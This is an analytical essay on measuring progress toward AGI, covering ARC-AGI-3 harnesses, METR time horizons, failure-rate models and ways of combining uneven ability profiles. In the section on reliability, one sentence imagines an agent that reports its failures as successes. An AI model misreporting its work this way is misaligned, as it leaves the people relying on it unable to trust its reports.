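More reasoning improved the results of the standard runs. It also cut their cost from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. ARC Prize also reports that Astra took fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure almost certainly comes from the adapter runs, since a model that did so well could hardly have scored only 62.7%.

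Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. That comparison is unfair, but her title goes too far the other way, because the model and the harness both made a large difference. On the hidden games with the standard harness, Sol got 7.8% and Astra got 62.7%. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol got only 38.3% on the easier games.

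### An obstacle or a missing part

Astra's scores rise steeply with effort in the standard harness and stay flat in the adapter, although the adapter scores are near 100% and have little room to rise. A similar difference would appear between board game players with and without memory of their earlier thoughts. A player who forgot their thoughts after every move and had only their own notes to go on would play badly, but nobody would conclude much about their intelligence. Thinking longer before each move would help them more than it would help a player with a normal memory, because they would have to reconstruct the game every time.

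Constantin notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so a good part of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a better record of the game itself rather than from preserved reasoning.

It is also possible to see the adapter as supplying something that Astra lacks. People decide for themselves what to remember, and the standard harness does let a model write notes, so a model that took better notes would do better. This has already happened. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

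| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

So the standard score measures a real ability, and the models differ a lot in it. But most people think of a different ability when they hear that a model failed at simple games.

A harness can remove an obstacle or supply a missing part, depending mostly on what it contains. The adapter contains nothing about the games. It returns the model's own work, and developers can switch on the same settings for any other job. Other harnesses contain a strategy devised by people. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from researchers at Duke who had seen three of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had solved part of the problem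 themselves. The same division follows from Harding and Sharadin's view of capabilities, under which a tester may vary the conditions but not hand over the answer.

Some harnesses fall in between. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan their moves. This method is useful for nearly any unfamiliar system, but people supplied it. The 99% is also partly due to reruns, because they used another model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. In September, less than two months after the July harness, the foundation observed Astra working this way by itself, turning games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

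The foundation had predicted this in April, when it said that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning had done so already, starting as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later becoming part of o1. That supports the proximity argument in one respect, because a missing part may be quick to add once somebody knows what it is. But it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol already had the ability, since Astra is a different model.

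The December competition also shows how much people can add. Entrants had to run their systems offline on modest hardware. Four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It used an open Chinese model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts for each game. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices in design and training. The foundation keeps results like these apart from the official scores because it believes they measure the designers' intelligence as well as the system's.

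### Why a full score does not prove AGI

When the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3, its team wrote about the gap between how people and AI learn. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," The Decoder quoted them as saying. By that standard, a system that still has the gap is not AGI, but closing it would not prove that a system is AGI, and the foundation did not claim that Astra is. The foundation's definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, while the games leave out language, factual knowledge and anything that takes much longer than 20 minutes.

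The games also measure efficiency only by the number of moves, so thinking and running code don't affect the score. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as a fair common measure for people and machines, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it strongly favours heavy computation before each move over trial and error. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A person solves most of them in a few minutes. By the foundation's definition, an AGI learns as efficiently as a person, and Astra does so if efficiency is measured in moves but not if it is measured in money.

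A bigger difficulty is that Chollet's definition requires a tester to know how much practice a system has had, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra trained on thousands of invented games. The foundation tried to guard against such training by making the hidden games very different from the public ones. That is a much better defence than ARC-AGI-1 had, but a system could still have trained on games varied enough to cover both.

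Other critics reject the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that Chollet ties AGI so closely to one class of puzzle that the tests may measure only a talent for such puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet had already admitted in 2019 that he had not shown that success on the puzzles predicts success at anything else, and said that his was not the "one true" definition.

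### Whether the goalposts moved

The foundation has replaced each version after AI began to solve it, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. This looks like moving the goalposts. Chollet answered that charge in 2019 with his argument about chess: people are right to think less of a task once a machine can do it, because only the ability to learn new tasks matters. But this answer doesn't work for ARC-AGI, since its puzzles were supposed to test exactly that ability. He suggested that a program that solved them as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the idea highly speculative.

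It is fairer to ask whether the designers named the new target before AI reached the old one. Chollet did so for ARC-AGI-3. In his 2019 paper, he listed the puzzles' weaknesses, including that a fixed grid allows little of the trial and error involved in real problem-solving. He proposed letting the solver interact with the task and testing AI on unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 carries out that plan, so a critic cannot say that Chollet invented the requirement after o3 succeeded.

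The fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to defend as a test of general intelligence. According to Faisal, it will require new ideas, which the foundation calls the invention gap. The tests have already become harder for people. Puzzles that took 30 seconds gave way to puzzles that took 300, and then to games that can take 20 minutes and that some testers never finish. If most people cannot do the tasks in ARC-AGI-4, an AI that fails them may still be as general as most people.

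The first version lasted about five years, the second about one year and the third about five months. These times depend as much on how many companies were trying as on the distance to AGI, so the trend can't simply be extended to zero. Few took the first version seriously until the foundation attached a large prize to it in 2024. A low score is also a poor guide to how much time remains. Anyone who concluded from the 7.8% score in July that these games were far from being solved was wrong by September.

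### Chollet on the remaining distance

The foundation's April 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet designed, gives no date for AGI. It says that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation are "still well outside our reach". It argues that today's models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and a computer can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. The paper therefore objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence" and attributes the unevenness to what companies have trained the models to do.

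This is a form of the different-kind argument. Astra's score is hard to reconcile with it, because the games require no specialist knowledge and the foundation built the hidden ones to be unlike anything public. A defender can reply that training works well in fields like games, where a computer can check a win. The reply may be right, but it relies on a guess about how OpenAI trained Astra.

The claim about people is too strong as well, and Chollet's 2019 paper contains a counterexample. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concluded that human intelligence is specialised and that general intelligence is a matter of degree. On that view, "how far away is AGI?" has no single answer until someone says which tasks count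 and how efficiently a system must learn them.

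## Long tasks: how far occasional success lies from dependable success

The ARC-AGI-3 games take a person about 20 minutes at most, while a lot of paid work takes days. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures how well AI agents do as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, though agents usually work several times faster. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

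### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempt the tasks first. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

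log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how well the agent does on one-minute tasks, and β reflects how steeply its success falls each time the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂ t equals α/β. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 80%.

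Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) that the best AI's 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time. The study's leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%.

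Growth has been faster since. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January 2026, and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

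The longest horizons are also the least certain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks.

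The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the timings could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doublings in task length may also not all be equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as the time people need goes from two minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a tenfold increase.

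### One failure rate for every minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of METR's first results. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Then doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Writing T50 for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

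S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. To find the horizon for some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145, times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

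The best 50% horizon passed eight hours in early 2026. For the 99% horizon to reach eight hours as well, it has to grow by a factor of 69, or about six doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes two years, so on these assumptions an AI would do eight-hour tasks with 99% success from about early 2028. (Ord used the older seven-month figure and got about four years.) Raising the standard to 99.9% takes just over three more doublings, or another year.

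If Ord's model is right, ability on long tasks and reliability on short ones are the same thing. An agent with an eight-hour half-life fails about 8% of the time in each hour of work. To succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks, it would have to fail only about 0.13% of the time per hour. Each halving of the failure rate would double the agent's time horizon at every success rate, without requiring any new ability. The METR trend would then be a trend in reliability, which the proximity argument depends on.

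The two-year figure depends on the failure rate being constant, horizons continuing to double every four months, and the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons staying the same as both grow. Nobody has checked the last assumption, because METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon has done so. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

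### Evidence on the failure rate

The data at first seemed to support Ord's curve, which fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord's curve predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is close for such noisy data.

People did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them less than a 1% chance at 12 hours. (Ord's own figure of 6.25% is too high because it halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) They succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, which would support the different-kind argument, but he also noted that a mixture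 of more and less able testers would produce the same pattern.

Later fits found a milder version of this in AI. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews them. They use a more flexible formula,

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^κ)

in which κ = 1 gives Ord's model and a smaller κ means that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. One analysis from 2026 puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. Zhao quotes Ord's revised view that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", hazard rate being the term for the risk of failing at the next moment.

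One might expect a falling failure rate to bring dependable work closer. It does the opposite. If the risk is concentrated at the start, an agent that succeeds half the time at eight hours must already fail fairly often on short tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a doubling time of four months, the different curves give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait until the 99% horizon is eight hours |
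|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes | 24 months |
| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 27 months |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.9 | 2.3 hours | 4 minutes | 27 months |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds | 41 months |

I would not take the 99% column literally. The same formula gives people a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second, which is absurd. A curve fitted to success rates in the middle range is weak evidence about the extremes. Also, people who fail one of METR's tasks may not know the tool it requires, which is different from being undependable at work they know.

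The curves also cannot show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. Most of the remaining attempts are at the lower-risk tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour. The overall failure rate falls even though the risk within each task stays the same. Zhao proves that such a mixture can produce any METR curve that isn't too steep, so a constant failure rate within each task is still possible.

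If every task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a similar four-hour task. The task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon. According to an analysis Zhao cites, it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4. Taken at face value, this means the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. It could also mean that long tasks are harder from the first minute, in which case comparing them with short ones would not show how the risk changes during a task.

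Zhao tested that second possibility on a chain of simple sums in which each answer goes into the next. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to do either 24 steps or 48, and the first 24 were identical. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. With a second model and chains twice as long, the difference was about 31 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models on an artificial task, but the result is evidence against treating a two-day job as two one-day jobs in a row. METR's long tasks are even less like a series of separate short jobs. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

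### What a 50% success rate consists of

Ord's model suggests that an agent at its 50% horizon has an even chance of success on every task of that length. If so, six attempts at a task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. But METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

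In the proximity argument, failures are lapses in an ability that the system has. That fits the third of tasks on which GPT-5 had mixed results. It doesn't fit the third that GPT-5 failed in all six attempts, though more attempts might have produced a success. An agent with a 50% success rate is therefore unreliable at some tasks and unable to do others, so the claim that it only needs to become dependable applies only to the first group.

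If the argument is right that abilities appear occasionally before they become dependable, tasks should move from "never" through "sometimes" to "always" as new models come out. If companies instead add skills one at a time, many tasks should jump from "never" to "always". METR publishes its run data, so someone could count how many tasks follow each pattern.

Average scores don't show how dependable an agent is, and they can be misleading about it. Suppose an agent always solves 40 out of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60. An improved version solves the same 40 every time and another 30 half the time. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, but it is less consistent, because its results on those 30 tasks vary from one attempt to the next, and a customer might well find it more annoying than the old version.

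*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study, divides reliability into consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (whether the agent copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures cause). It concludes that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

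AI agents could do useful work considerably sooner if their failures were predictable. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and recognises the other 20% can hand those to a person, which for many jobs is as good as succeeding at 99%. If an agent succeeds at 95% but reports its failures as successes, someone has to check all of its work. METR's horizons measure how often agents succeed, not whether they recognise their failures, so a lag calculated from the horizons may be too long for the first kind of agent.

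### General for a limited time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used task length to make partial generality precise. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects in pictures, telling whether a sentence is grammatical, answering trivia questions and guessing what happens if someone pushes a string. Longer times add tasks that need more thought, so AGI becomes a matter of degree rather than a single threshold.

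This makes the proximity argument clearer. A model that occasionally does week-long tasks may do short ones dependably, so one could argue that it is already general for short stretches and that those stretches are growing. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 working hours would succeed at 99% of tasks that take a person 35 minutes.

The difficulty estimates from Nguyen and Fithian are evidence against such a simple picture. If two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute ones, some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra had trouble working out what a user wanted, which a colleague often does in seconds.

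Ngo's definition also leaves open how much preparation the expert may have. A chess grandmaster can choose a strong move in one second because of years of practice, so a one-second task may draw on a lot of learning. If the definition allows such preparation, even a one-second AGI would need expertise in every field. METR instead compares its agents to a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project before.

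The largest difference between a time horizon and Ngo's t is breadth. A t-AGI has to do well on most cognitive tasks, while METR's headline figure covers software and closely related work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If some kind of work has a 50% horizon a thousand times shorter than software's, it would need ten doublings to reach software's current horizon. That would take more than three years if its horizon doubled every four months, the same pace as software's.

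### Work without an automatic check

The fields that lag tend to be those where a computer cannot check the answer. METR's November results include some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. On these design tasks, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

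Figures from inside AI companies show a gap even in computer work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' 80% horizons on staff's own tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks. The METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

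Part of the difference comes from what real tasks require. Someone who has worked on a project for a year knows things that nobody wrote down, and METR deliberately leaves such knowledge out of its tasks. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. But an 80% horizon is an unreliable measure for real work. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% at any length, however dependable it is. Naam's figures therefore show that METR's horizons don't apply to office work, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the gap is due to the models.

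The clearest sign of progress outside automatically checked tasks comes from freelance work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and counted how often evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent reached this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

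The rise from 2.5% over the following year is good evidence that abilities which first appear occasionally can spread quickly, even without a program to mark the answers, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the early successes as luck. The results also show that a software horizon is a poor guide to other work, because GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long software tasks but satisfied the evaluators on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

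It is harder to tell here whether reliability improved with ability, because 41.3% is a share of projects, like the average scores above. Fable 5.2 may succeed at the same projects every time, in which case more consistency would not help with the remaining 59%. If it instead succeeds at different ones each time, a client who ordered five versions and kept the best would already get acceptable work far more often than 41% of the time. Running each project several times would show which is closer to the truth.

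## Two Gemini models: turning an uneven profile into a distance

A time horizon covers one kind of work at a time. Measuring how far a model is from AGI requires putting very different abilities on a common scale and combining them, even when the model is far better than people at one and far worse at another. Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team who define jaggedness as a difference from people, have proposed such a scale. Their worked example uses two of Google's own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

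### Scores in human standard deviations

The example compares mathematics with visual reasoning. The mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, a competition of 15 hard problems for strong school students. Entrants solve 6.24 problems on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. Its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations, is

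z = (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99

which puts it in roughly the top 3% of entrants. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model got 41%, so its z-score there is −1.02, and about 84% of people would do better.

Z-scores have no upper limit. A program that multiplies numbers a million times faster than a person would have a z-score large enough to outweigh everything else in its profile. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores, counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Clipping also hides any improvement in an ability already far beyond the human range.

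The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's own clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's score on task i, and z̄ is its average score. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
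| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because its visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations and its mathematics by only 0.3.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks can only illustrate the method, and they leave real measurements to later research. The drop in the index also needs careful interpretation. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve in mathematics and a lot of room on the puzzles. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because the two maximum scores are different distances above the human average.

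The two scores also compare the models with different groups of people. The mathematics score uses AIME entrants, who are good at mathematics, while the puzzle score uses people in general. If the comparison group for mathematics were ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3, which would make the index 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

The index doesn't measure distance to AGI, because it would fall to 0 if Gemini 3 Pro's mathematical ability dropped to the level of its visual reasoning.

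### AGI as a capability floor

Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a capability floor, so they instead judge progress toward it by the level a system reaches on its weakest abilities. Stronger abilities are spikes above that floor. On this view, a better mathematics score brings a model no closer to AGI if its weakest ability has not improved.

In the two-task example, the floor rises from −1.02 to 0.47. Taken literally, this means Gemini 3 Pro is better than the average person even at what it does worst. That is obviously false, and the floor is this high only because the list is so short. Adding a task can lower the floor but never raise it, so someone who wants a low floor can always look for another task. The ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, appeared two months after the paper came out, and the leading models scored below 1% on them. Including the games would have put the floor far below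 the human average.

It is also not obvious where to set the floor, because people are weak in some abilities too. If human intelligence consisted of ten unrelated abilities, only one person in 1,024 would be above average in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be only one in 11. A floor at the human average would therefore disqualify most people, so a sensible floor has to be lower, at a level that nearly everyone reaches in nearly every ability.

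The floor also doesn't measure how soon AI will have major effects. Morris and colleagues expect that a very low floor would limit a model's effects, since even a brilliant mathematician needs some memory and planning to get anything done. But they also think that AI with high enough spikes could transform society long before the floor reaches the level of AGI. A spike in programming ability could even speed up the research that raises the floor. A low floor is therefore good evidence that a system isn't AGI yet, but much weaker evidence that AGI is years away.

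### Ten abilities and one score

A few months earlier, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known attempt to turn a profile into a single number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." The definition rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists built up over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

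Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from that theory, leaving out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 points counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
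| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition lists tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand and dispute someone else's grades. Some of the tasks are ones a psychologist might give a patient, such as recalling a story after a delay. Equal weights lead to some odd point values, with drawing circles quickly with a mouse worth one point and deductive reasoning worth two.

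GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is the most important number in the table. The model could hold a lot of text in its current conversation, but it could not permanently retain what it learned there. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for the usual workarounds, such as pasting a whole project into the prompt because the model will not remember it, or connecting the model to a search engine because it makes up facts. The results can look like general ability until the job lasts for weeks and no longer fits in the prompt. This is a reason for supporters of the proximity argument to be cautious, since a strength that compensates for a missing ability is easily mistaken for the ability itself.

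No later official scores seem to exist. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on their table. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests and frameworks for AGI, and found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of their dimensions. That is a practical problem for anyone who thinks AGI requires a minimum level in every ability, because an unmeasured ability might be the weakest.

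Andrej Karpathy estimates that AGI is about a decade away. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) replies that the score of 57 on the new framework suggests we are already about halfway there, and that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

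A straight line through the two totals gives nearly the same answer. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that pace it would pass 95 in the late summer of 2028. But three of the ten abilities did not improve, so extending their scores in the same way predicts no improvement. If those three stayed where they are and the other seven became perfect, the total would only reach 77. Khoja's forecast therefore depends on someone solving problems on which the scores show no progress. That may well happen, but a total about halfway to AGI is not evidence that it will.

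### How the averaging rule decides the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Yet they add up the ten scores, which lets a high score in one area make up for a very low one in another. They acknowledge this problem with the example of a system that has a total score of 90 but scores zero on storing memories, and so would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

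How close the amnesiac system is to AGI depends on how its scores are combined. It scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on one, so its arithmetic mean is 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. Its lowest score is also 0. The system is therefore 90% of the way to AGI by the first measure and 0% by the other two, and no further testing of it could settle which is right.

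Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to combine such rules instead of choosing between them. They all belong to one family, the generalized means:

Mₚ = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

The sᵢ are the n ability scores, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the formula's result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

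| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | All ten at 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 | 90 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 | just under 40 | 57 |

The last column shows an invented model with the same total as GPT-5 but an even profile. Every rule gives the same result for this model, so the differences between their results for GPT-5 come entirely from its uneven profile.

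Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, not 0, because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant to keep a single zero from making the whole mean 0. A constant a thousand times smaller would have given 8. He also takes it as support that 24 is close to GPT-5 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, about 18%. But two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident, and within months another GPT-5 model scored 75% on the public version of those puzzles.

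The strict rules also measure improvement poorly. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30 out of 100 instead of 0 on storing long-term memories. The ordinary mean rises by 3 points, from 57 to 60, while the true geometric mean jumps from 0 to 54. Someone who used the geometric mean to measure distance would have reported no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and then more than half the distance covered in one step.

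Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning about new problems is an average that includes full marks for deduction and a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati recalculated it with geometric means, the 70% became 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. If the tester divides the abilities finely enough, almost any system or person will score zero on at least one.

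The right rule depends on how well one ability can substitute for another, which varies with the job. For an afternoon's programming, a long prompt is a good substitute for long-term memory, and the ordinary mean is not too misleading. For a year in an office it is a poor substitute, and something closer to the lowest score would be a better guide. No single rule can be right for all the tasks that "general" covers. Google DeepMind's own later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), avoids choosing one. It also divides intelligence into ten faculties, but it produces a "cognitive profile" of strengths and weaknesses.

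### Models that get better at everything and stay jagged

Adding up abilities makes more sense if a single thing lies behind them, and something like this seems to be true in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, or *g*, the one number that best predicts all of a person's scores. It is a statistical summary and may not correspond to a single thing in the brain.

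Researchers have found the same pattern across language models, and it is stronger there.

| Study | Models | Share of the differences between models that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 75% |
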